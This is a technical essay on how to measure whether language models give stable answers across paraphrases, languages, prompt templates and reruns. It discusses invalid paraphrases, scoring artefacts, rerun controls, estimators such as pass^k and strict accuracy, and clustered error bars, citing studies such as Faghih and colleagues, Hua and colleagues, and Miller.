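When a model is right in English and wrong in another language, a translation error may be the cause. For example, the correct answer to "How many zeros are there in a billion?" is nine in English. In French, *billion* means a million million, and the English billion is a *milliard*. If the translator keeps the word *billion*, an evaluator using the English answer key would mark the correct French answer, twelve, as wrong and classify the model's English answer as fragile, even though the model made no mistake.

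If the translation is sound, the correct English answer shows that the model can produce the fact in at least one wording. It may still lack the vocabulary to understand the question in the other language, or fail to connect a foreign spelling of a name with what it learned in English. An evaluator can look for these causes in several ways:

- A fluent speaker who has not seen the original can answer the translated question or translate it back. If the result differs from the original, the item is faulty.
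- Several strong models can answer the same translation. If they all give the same "wrong" answer, the translation is suspect, though the models may also share a misconception.
- The model can translate the question into English before answering. If it translates correctly and then answers correctly, it understood the question and can produce the fact, so its difficulty lies in retrieving the fact directly from the other language.
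- The evaluator can use several wordings in each language, since one failure may be due to wording and have little to do with language.

The last check matters because models can answer paraphrases less consistently in their weaker languages, as well as give different answers across languages. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard found that two early multilingual models were inconsistent across English paraphrases and even less consistent across paraphrases in each of 45 other languages.

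### Comparing the kinds of change

Separate studies use different models and questions, so their results are a poor basis for deciding which kind of change does the most damage. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies four kinds of change to the same items. Its benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items: 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each item appears in its original wording and in versions that paraphrase it or change its format, context or language, for a total of 76,766 queries, or about 17 per item. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families with greedy decoding.

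Changing the language lowered accuracy most consistently, with large drops in several model families. Some of the other changes barely affected accuracy, and the pattern varied between families. Individual answers could still change with the context. One model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico when asked the original question, but in Pakistan when the question came with a different context. In another example, the answer to which network broadcast the television series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon to MTV when the question was in a different language. Shi and colleagues chose these examples because the answers had changed, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

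Part of the language effect may come from the translations. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, and 20 people screened the benchmark for changes of meaning. If they divided it evenly, each read over 3,800 queries. Each person read a separate part, so there is no measure of how many errors they missed.

The benchmark also has two scores based on a model's internal representations. One measures how far an item's representation moves when the question changes, and the other measures how well the relative distances between related items are preserved. Shi and colleagues applied these scores to items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They left out one kind of change at a time, computed the scores from the other three, and measured accuracy on the one left out. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% on the items with the most stable representations and 66.3% on those with the least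 stable.

Some of that loss would occur even if the changed questions were no harder than the originals. The comparison includes only items the model answered correctly in the original wording, so it counts the correct answers lost and leaves out any gained on other items.

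## How much of the measured instability comes from the test itself?

A model can appear to change its answer because of how researchers built or scored the test. This can happen in three ways:

- A variant changes the question's meaning or makes it harder, so comparing its answer with the original is no longer fair.
- The scoring method counts a correct answer as wrong because of how the model expressed it.
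- The model's answers vary even when the prompt stays exactly the same, and the evaluator blames the new wording.

### Do the paraphrases ask the same question?

Researchers check paraphrases in three main ways. They can use a language model to judge whether the original and the paraphrase have the same meaning. They can run an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, in both directions. They can also have human annotators check a sample.

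The entailment check has to run both ways because a paraphrase can lose a detail. If a paraphrase of a word problem shortens "Tom bought twelve apples on Monday" to "Tom bought twelve apples", the original still implies the paraphrase, so checking only that direction would miss the change. The reverse check fails because the paraphrase does not imply that Tom bought the apples on Monday.

Faghih and colleagues used all three checks. GPT-4.1 mini judged, yes or no, whether the two questions were interchangeable, and an entailment model had to score each pair at least 0.75 in each direction. Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. One weakness is that GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the paraphrases, so if it misread a question and wrote a bad paraphrase, the same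 misreading could lead it to approve that paraphrase.

Agreement of 92% to 98% sounds high, but small error rates add up over an item's variants. If a share *v* of paraphrases is invalid and each item has *k* paraphrases, the share of items with at least one invalid paraphrase is

1 − (1 − *v*)ᵏ

If 4% of paraphrases are invalid and each item has five, about 18% of items (1 − 0.96⁵) will have at least one invalid paraphrase. Suppose a model answers every question correctly as worded, and each invalid paraphrase has a different correct answer from the original. Scored against the original answer key, the model would have a strict accuracy of only 82%. Its mean variant accuracy, with the original included, would still be about 97%.

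The table applies the formula to Faghih and colleagues' figures. It treats every disagreement with the annotators as an invalid paraphrase and assumes eight paraphrases per item, close to the GSM8K average.

| Benchmark | Invalid paraphrases | Items with at least one | GPT-4.1's correct answers that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 47% | 26% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 22% | 35% |
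| TruthfulQA | 2.0% | 15% | 23% |

On GSM8K, invalid paraphrases are common enough to explain all of GPT-4.1's fragile answers. On the other two benchmarks, they could explain at most about two thirds of them. The true shares are probably much lower, because a model can often still give the expected answer to a slightly altered question, and faulty paraphrases may cluster on the items hardest to reword.

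A stricter filter gives more direct evidence. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for Llama-3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%) and rose slightly for Qwen-3 0.6B (17.7% to 18.8%). Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to have caused a third to a half of the mismatches in the two stronger models, but few of those in the weaker ones. This estimate is rough because the stronger models' drops amount to only about a dozen items each.

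Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for the general pattern, but on GSM8K the size of the effect in strong models clearly depends on it. Bad paraphrases also affect strict accuracy more than the mismatch rate, because a single one is enough to fail an item but rarely changes the majority label.

None of these checks detects a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but is harder to follow. Whether a flip on such a paraphrase should count depends on the purpose of the test. Users write clumsy questions, so the flip matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the wording might also confuse a person who knew the answer.

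Paraphrases can also be too similar. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote two rewordings of each of 200 questions, and for 138 questions the two were identical. Under greedy decoding, such duplicates make the tested model look more stable than it is.

### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions and option labels but not the questions. They scored the answers with conventional methods, such as log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave Gemini the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it to judge whether the reply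 matched the correct answer.

With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing. Gemma-2 almost certainly kept its knowledge of science when the template changed, since the judge found correct answers under every template. One template required the reply "I have chosen option" followed by the model's choice, and others numbered the options instead of lettering them. If the scored candidate answers don't fit the form the template requires, their probabilities may be a poor measure of which option the model would choose.

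Rigid matching causes similar errors in free-form answers. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". For MATH, however, Hua and colleagues used a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions, and model rankings were as consistent across templates as with the judge (0.96 for both).

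These results show that scoring caused most of the variation in total accuracy. They don't show that individual answers were stable, because gains and losses can cancel out. Hua and colleagues' human grading suggests that many answers did change. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, but for only 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so more than a quarter of the questions had both correct and incorrect answers.

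The highest figure, 88% on SimpleQA, is weak evidence that correct answers are stable. Six of the 50 questions changed between correct and incorrect. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' tests. If it did about as well here, it got roughly eight of the 50 right under a typical template.

Faghih and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. They graded free-form answers with a panel of models and still found that a third of GPT-4.1's correct SimpleQA answers failed on some paraphrase. Grading errors can accumulate over variants just as faulty paraphrases do, but short factual answers are easy to grade. The chance-corrected agreement between Hua and colleagues' judge and the human majority was 0.98 on SimpleQA but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where grading errors could produce many false flips.

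Rewording an instruction can also break the output format while the answer stays the same. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) tested eight small open-weight models on sorting 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and replying in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The instructions were worded in four ways. One rewording cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of readable JSON from 98.6% to 31.2%, yet the model chose the same category as before for 94.1% of the excerpts. A scorer that accepted only readable JSON would have recorded a large drop in accuracy.

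### ParaEval and the wording of the options

Log-likelihood scoring has a further problem when the candidates are full answers instead of letters. A model may give a correct option a low probability because its wording is unusual. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a scoring method called ParaEval to correct for this. Claude Opus 4.6 writes about five paraphrases of every option, correct and incorrect, and each option gets the score of its most probable wording:

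score of option *i* = maxⱼ log P(*a*ᵢⱼ | *q*)

where *a*ᵢⱼ is wording *j* of option *i*. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Suppose the correct option, "the rate of the motion", has a log-probability of −12 and a wrong option has −9. Standard scoring picks the wrong option. If "speed of movement" has −7 and no wording of the wrong option does better than −8, ParaEval picks the correct one.

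To test the method, the researchers compared models trained on the same content in different wording. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same documents, which were machine-translated for the Spanish models. At 3 billion parameters, the English model led the Spanish one on MMLU by 3.8 points under standard scoring and by 0.5 under ParaEval. They also trained a small English model on text that they had translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, it trailed the ordinary English model by 4.4 points under standard scoring but led by 1.3 under ParaEval. The method removed most of the first gap and slightly overcorrected the second.

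Janeiro and colleagues also replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase, which raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 to 14 points. They take this as evidence that many errors under standard scoring come from mismatched phrasing. The evidence is weak, because choosing the best of several wordings for one option would favor that option even if the model had no relevant knowledge. Giving the same advantage to the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. When every option got its best wording, scores changed much less, with some rising and others falling. The 8-billion-parameter English model gained 2.3 points on ARC-Challenge and lost 3.0 on HellaSwag.

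ParaEval takes a maximum over wordings to test whether the model has learned a fact in any form, while strict accuracy takes a minimum to test whether the model answers correctly in every form. ParaEval is still much harder to pass by luck than any-variant accuracy, because it produces only one answer per question. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% regardless of the number of paraphrases.

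An evaluator could also combine the two by using ParaEval to score each paraphrase of a question, then counting the item as correct only if the model gets every paraphrase right. The wording of the options would then have less influence on the result, and any remaining flips would be more likely to come from the wording of the question.

### Asking the same question again

Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes the remaining variation to items on which the model gives two answers nearly equal probability, and notes that some reasoning models don't allow a temperature of zero. The usual control is to repeat the identical prompt, measure how often the answer changes, and subtract that rate from the rate at which answers change between wordings.

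Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time with either of two wordings. The wording makes no difference, yet one run of each will disagree on correctness 48% of the time. Two runs of the same wording also disagree 48% of the time, so the subtraction gives zero, as it should. More generally, let *p*ₗ and *q*ₗ be the probabilities of answer *l* under the two wordings. Subtracting the average disagreement within each wording from the disagreement between them leaves

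½ Σₗ (*p*ₗ − *q*ₗ)²

The remainder after the subtraction is zero only if the two wordings give the same probabilities. But because it is the square of the difference between those probabilities, it can make a real effect look small. A fall from 90% correct to 50% leaves 16 percentage points, and a fall from 70% to 60% leaves only one.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies the subtraction to a system that searches a collection of documents before answering. Changing the collection altered the answers 6.4 percentage points more often than repeating the same set-up did (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.8). On a subset of 100 questions, the difference for one model was 6.25 points, but its accuracy did not change.

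Maiti and Chowdhury provide the figures for a similar calculation on rewording. They ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2 and report how often the category stayed the same across the three runs of the base prompt. The second column below assumes that each unstable item splits two to one, so two of its three pairs of runs disagree. The third column is the average disagreement between the base prompt and its three rewordings.

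| Model | Identical prompt, pairs that disagree | Reworded prompt, pairs that disagree | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 8.2% | 5.0 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 1.9% | 6.6% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8.1% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.5 |

Without the control, Llama-3 8B looks the least stable of the four models. With the control subtracted, rewording affects Llama-3 8B only half as much as it affects Mistral-7B, and has almost no measurable effect on Falcon3-7B. The control may overestimate the test's own instability, because it seems to count unreadable JSON as a changed category while the comparison between wordings does not. If so, the true effect of rewording is larger than the last column shows.

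Results on repeated prompts vary much more for some models and tasks than for others. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested models on choosing and filling in calls to software tools. At a temperature of zero, only 0.7% to 2.7% of items ever changed between reruns, and rewording the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation, measured by standard deviation. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a wider range for 14 models that each answered 294 questions twice. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, or about 11%.

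Flip rates are therefore hard to interpret without a rerun as a control. Faghih and colleagues use deterministic decoding and don't describe a rerun. Still, GPT-4.1's losses on SimpleQA are too large to be explained mostly by answers that flip on a rerun, if only one or two percent do.

Strict accuracy needs its own version of the control because it depends on all the answers to an item, not on pairs. The evaluator can run the original prompt as many times as there are variants and compute strict accuracy over those runs. A model with a 95% chance of answering an item correctly on each run would get nine out of nine right only 63% of the time. Strict accuracy across the variants would be evidence that wording matters only if it fell below that level.

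A claim that a model is sensitive to one particular kind of change also needs a comparison with an unrelated change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without that comparison, the gender result would have looked like evidence of bias.

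### Checks before a flip counts against the model

A perturbation set should pass the following checks before its flips count as evidence of instability:

- Someone other than the writer of the variants, whether a person or a different model, confirms that each still has the original correct answer. The evaluator reports the estimated error rate per variant and the share of items it could affect.
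- A program removes duplicates and checks details that must not change, such as the numbers in a word problem.
- People read a sample of the variants on which answers changed. Failures shared by many strong models deserve particular attention, because they may point to a faulty variant.
- The scorer accepts equivalent answers and records unreadable replies and abstentions separately from wrong answers. People also check its verdicts on a sample of flips.
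- The evaluator repeats the original prompt as often as there are variants, with the same model version and settings, and reports the resulting flip rate and strict accuracy.
- If the claim concerns one kind of change, such as a patient's gender, the evaluator compares it with neutral edits of about the same length.

If a variant fails a check, the evaluator should remove it for every model and recalculate all the scores. Removing it only for the models that answered it incorrectly would make those models look more stable than the rest.

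## How many variants does it take to call an answer stable?

The answer depends on how often a model would fail on the acceptable wordings that nobody tested. As before, let *p*ᵢ be the share of all acceptable variants of item *i* that the model answers correctly. If the evaluator draws *k* variants from this pool independently and at random, the model's chance of getting them all right is *p*ᵢᵏ. Strict accuracy over *k* variants therefore estimates

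(1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢᵏ

With *k* = 1 this is mean variant accuracy. It falls as *k* grows, unless every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1. The table shows three invented models, each with a mean variant accuracy of 80%. In the last row, *p* follows a Beta(4,1) distribution, which puts most items near 1 and progressively fewer at lower values. The average of *p*ᵏ is then 4/(4 + *k*).

| How *p* varies between items | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
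|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 for every item | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| *p* = 1 for 80% of items, 0 for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| *p* follows Beta(4,1) | 80% | 67% | 44% | 29% | 17% |

Over five variants, the models' strict accuracy ranges from 33% to 80%. Strict scores with different *k* are not comparable, since in the last row the same model scores 67% over two variants and 29% over ten.

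GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K show the same decline. Strict accuracy over two variants equals the mean variant accuracy minus half the rate at which pairs disagree about correctness. Faghih and colleagues report a mean of 89.7% and a pairwise disagreement of 0.08, or about 0.09 after excluding pairs that match a response with itself, so strict accuracy over two variants would be about 85%. Over the full set, which averages between nine and ten variants per item, strict accuracy is 70.0%. It would be below 40% if every item had the same *p*, so the failures must be concentrated on some of the items.

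Changing the filter also changes *k*. The standard checks left an average of 8.44 paraphrases per GSM8K item. Adding GPT-5 as a further check left 7.30, and adding GPT-5.4 mini instead left 4.37. Strict accuracy would tend to rise under the stricter filters even if every discarded paraphrase had been valid.

### Scoring every item at the same *k*

An evaluator with *n* variants of an item can estimate strict accuracy for any *k* up to *n*. If the model got *c* of them right, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* variants that contain no failure:

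C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With nine right out of ten and *k* = 5, this is 126/252 = 0.5, because the one failure appears in half of the sets of five. The average over items is an unbiased estimate of strict accuracy at *k*, and it allows a fair comparison between items with different numbers of variants, provided each has at least *k*.

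Researchers use the same formula for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for tasks such as customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, so it corresponds to any-variant accuracy. Each *τ-bench* trial repeats the same task, and results vary because the agent's and the simulated user's messages are randomly sampled. Pass^k there measures reliability under repetition, while strict accuracy with greedy decoding measures reliability under rewording, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

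Neither metric can be computed from a single run when *k* is above 1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises related work for often reporting only pass@1, frequently from one run.

An unbiased average can still be a very poor estimate for one item. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But with ten trials and *k* = 8, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so one more success would have made it nine times as large. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 17%.

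*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a related distinction between sets drawn from past runs and the future attempts whose success they estimate. For an item with *p* = 0.8, ten variants and *k* = 5, the true probability that all five answers are correct is 33%, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The average of the estimates for 1,000 such items has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

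*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each business task 20 times and rejects the unbiased estimator because it is zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes. The paper instead reports (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which avoids those zeros but overstates reliability on average. For the item with *p* = 0.8, it would average 41% instead of 33%. The unbiased estimator is therefore better for a benchmark score, where its zeros on some items offset its overestimates on others.

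### What ten out of ten shows about one answer

Suppose a model answers all *n* variants of an item correctly, and let *q* = 1 − *p* be its chance of failing on another randomly drawn variant. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which *n* successes in a row would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The table includes two cases with one failure, which need a slightly longer calculation.

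| Variants answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error probability |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 9 of 10 | 39% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 92 of 93 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The bound of 26% means that ten variants are too few to rule out a failure rate nearly that high. It is not an estimate of how often the model fails. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model has a 10% chance of failing on each variant of every item. About 349 items would pass all ten variants and count as stable, although the model is no more reliable on them than on the other 651.

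Results from the rest of the benchmark can improve the estimate for one item. If *p* follows the Beta(4,1) distribution across items, the chance that an eleventh variant fails after ten successes is 1 in 15, or about 7%. If every *p* were 0 or 1, one correct answer would show that the item was stable. But this reasoning holds only if the item resembles the rest of the benchmark, which an unusual question may not.

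Option order is an easier case than wording, which has no complete list of variants to test. A four-option question has only 24 orders, so an evaluator using deterministic decoding can cover them all by running each one once.

Testing more paraphrases also raises the chance that at least one is invalid. If 4% of paraphrases are invalid, about 91% of items will have at least one invalid paraphrase in a set of 59, so the evaluator would have to check almost every paraphrase.

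### Why paraphrases from one generator are not independent

These bounds assume that each variant is an independent draw from the pool the evaluator cares about. Paraphrases from a single model usually aren't, because they share its vocabulary, syntax and interpretation of the question. Faghih and colleagues added variety by giving GPT-4.1 mini tips and tones, but the wordings still reflect how that model writes.

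*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the effect of such a shared influence for repeated trials of an agent. Let *ξ* be a condition that all *k* trials share, here the style of the generator, and let *p*(*ξ*) be the chance of success under that condition. If the trials are independent once *ξ* is fixed, then

pass^k = E[*p*(*ξ*)ᵏ] ≥ (E[*p*(*ξ*)])ᵏ

where E is the average over conditions. Shared conditions therefore make a long run of successes more likely than the average success rate would suggest.

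Suppose a model answers an item correctly in 90% of writing styles and incorrectly in the other 10%, regardless of the exact wording. If the evaluator draws ten paraphrases, each in an independently chosen style, the model will answer all ten correctly 35% of the time. If all ten share one randomly chosen style, the model will answer them all correctly 90% of the time, so ten successes are no more informative than one.

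The bound of 26% after ten paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini therefore applies only to further paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini under the same prompts. Extending it to users' questions requires an argument that users write similarly. An evaluator can check this by adding wordings from other models and from people, then comparing failure rates by source. If the tested model fails much more often on people's wordings, more paraphrases from GPT-4.1 mini will not correct the estimate.

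### Some losses are expected after selecting correct answers

A retention rate is computed over the items a model answered correctly in their original wording. Some of these items will fail on later variants even if the original wording was no easier than the others. If the model has probability *p* = 0.5 of answering an item correctly on any wording, the item has an even chance of entering this group and then an even chance of failing on the next variant.

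If the original is a random draw like the others, the expected retention rate over *k* variants, counting the original, is

E[*p*ᵏ] / E[*p*]

For the three invented models, this gives 41%, 100% and 56% at *k* = 5. Under the Beta(4,1) distribution, the model fails the next variant for one in six of the items it originally answered correctly. It also gets the next variant right for two thirds of the items it originally missed, so its average accuracy stays at 80%.

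This selection effect weakens the inference that the model had memorised the original wording or found it unusually easy, although the fragile answers are still fragile. An evaluator can test that inference by treating each paraphrase in turn as the original and recalculating the retention rate. The average of these rates will be close to strict accuracy divided by mean variant accuracy.

For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, that ratio is 25.0/37.4, or 67%, and its actual retention rate is 65%. On GSM8K the figures are 78% and 74%. Most of the losses would therefore have occurred whichever wording the benchmark had used. The larger gap on GSM8K fits the earlier evidence that its original wording is easier for models, although faulty paraphrases may account for some of the gap.

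### Error bars for answers that share an item

A test of 1,000 items in ten wordings produces 10,000 answers, but they contain much less information than answers to 10,000 unrelated questions. A model that lacks the fact an item tests will probably fail on most of that item's variants. The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between random samples of questions, assumes that answers are independent, so it is too small here.

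Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. A cluster is a group of related answers, in this case all the answers to one item. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score of answer *i* in cluster *c*, *s̄* the average score and *n* the total number of answers, then

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ꜀ − *s̄*))

where SE is the usual standard error. The added sum multiplies the deviations of each pair of answers in a cluster. If answers to the same item tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

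Miller's results for Anthropic models include MGSM, a benchmark whose translated questions are closely comparable to variants. It has 250 mathematics questions, each translated into several languages, for a total of 2,500. The clustered standard error on MGSM was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 by the usual formula. The ratio of 1.88 implies that the 2,500 answers were worth only about 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating such errors, cites this threefold difference as a result about repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller found it for different questions about shared passages.

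The correction applies to mean variant accuracy, which uses every answer, and requires no extra model calls. Strict accuracy already reduces each item to one score, so the usual standard-error formula works if the items are independent. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 25.0% on 1,040 SimpleQA items has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

When comparing two scores on the same items, Miller recommends calculating the difference for each item and finding the standard error of those differences. For the 0.1-point difference between GPT-4.1's original and majority-vote accuracy on SimpleQA, the paired standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 if the two scores are treated as independent. With pairing, a study can detect a much smaller effect of rewording on average accuracy.

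Miller also shows why repeating questions can only partly reduce the variance of an average score. Some of the variance comes from the choice of questions, and the rest comes from variation in the answers to each question. Asking each question *K* times divides the second part by *K* but leaves the first unchanged. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. The same arithmetic applies to independently drawn variants.

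### Estimating accuracy over many prompts

Some methods evaluate many prompts with fewer model runs by estimating the results that the evaluator did not collect. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of a model's accuracy over a fixed pool of prompt templates. From this distribution, the evaluator can read the accuracy of the median template or of one near the bottom.

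PromptEval borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each template *i* a value *θ*ᵢ for how favourable it is and each question *j* a difficulty *β*ⱼ, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

The evaluator runs a small, balanced selection of template-question pairs and fits these values to the results. The fitted model then predicts results for the pairs that were not run, and each template's estimated accuracy is the average of its observed and predicted results. A more elaborate version estimates *θ*ᵢ from features of the template's text, so that results from one template can improve the estimates for others with similar wording.

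Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates for 100 templates on MMLU using about as much compute as two single-template evaluations, instead of 100. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers per task. Estimating the best and worst templates took more, which is a drawback for anyone mainly interested in the worst case.

The low end of this distribution also differs from strict accuracy, which could be zero even if all 100 templates scored 80%. PromptEval's basic formula assumes that an unfavourable template lowers the chance of success on every question, but fragile answers often don't follow that pattern, since the same change can help on some questions and hurt on others. Although PromptEval is a good way to measure how much a benchmark score depends on the template, it is therefore a poor way to find out which answers are stable.

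*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses how many prompts an average score requires. To estimate the mean and variance of accuracy over all possible prompt settings, it treats each complete run of a benchmark with randomly chosen settings as one random sample. For multiple-choice questions, the settings are the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, their labels and the separators between them.

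Lior and colleagues first run a reference model on 100 draws and treat the result as the true value. They then find the smallest subset size at which estimates fall within a chosen margin of that result with high probability. They suggest a margin of one percentage point and a probability of at least 90%. Under the usual normal approximation, estimating the mean this precisely takes about 3 draws if accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between draws, and about 24 if it is 3 points.

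The required number of draws differed between models and benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model may be enough for planning how many draws to use. In the tests, the reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, cost $420 to run, compared with $100 for GPT-4o and $60 each for DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Three details of the method limit what its results can show. The smaller subsets come from the same 100 draws as the value treated as true, so their estimates must converge on it as the subset approaches 100, and the method will underestimate the number needed when that number is large. The margin of 0.01 is too loose for the variance. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025, so an estimate of zero would still fall within the margin. Finally, each SimpleQA draw uses a different random sample of 1,000 questions, which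 would make the scores vary even if the prompts had no effect.

Newer methods divide a fixed budget between items, prompts and repeated runs. In an MMLU test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt effects for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The method therefore added new items first, and extra prompts only after it had used all 200 items. Its confidence intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time. Intervals that ignored prompt effects did so only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

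*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a budget between new tasks and reruns of the same task, and uses disagreements between reruns to calculate the uncertainty. With 1,100 outputs for each model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the median width of its confidence intervals was 30.6% smaller than with uniform random sampling. The test covered random variation between runs and did not vary the prompt.

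Adding items is also a better use of a budget than adding variants for strict accuracy, though by a smaller margin. If *p* follows the Beta(4,1) distribution and *k* = 5, doubling the variants per item from five to ten cuts the sampling variance by about 38%, while doubling the number of items cuts it by half. But extra items do little to show whether one particular answer is stable. Lowering the error bound for that answer from 26% to 5% would still take 49 more correct answers to independently drawn variants of the question.

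## What does stability show that accuracy does not?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model's accuracy largely shows how stable its answers are. In their view, a model that has mastered a task gives the same answers however the question is presented, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That would save computation, because measuring robustness means testing each item on many variants.

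One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets: IMDB (is a film review positive or negative?), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), RewardBench (which of two responses is better?), MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Each model answered each item in 24 configurations, which varied the wording (two versions), the number of solved examples (two or four), the noise (three settings, such as tabs in place of spaces) and the temperature (0.2 or 0.6). An item counted as robust if the model gave the same answer in all 24, even if that answer was wrong. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

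Much of this relationship comes from differences between datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA. IMDB and BoolQ, the two easiest, also allow only two answers, while GPQA has four options and MMLU-Pro up to ten, which gives a model more ways to switch answers. Within one dataset, accuracy could be a poor predictor of robustness. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. Even with only 100 items, that gap is more than three standard errors.

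Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare robustness with a random baseline of *a*²⁴, where *a* is the model's accuracy. The baseline is 48% for an accuracy of 97% and close to zero below 80%, and the models score above it on every dataset. But it assumes all questions are equally difficult, so any model that is more accurate on some questions than on others will score above it.

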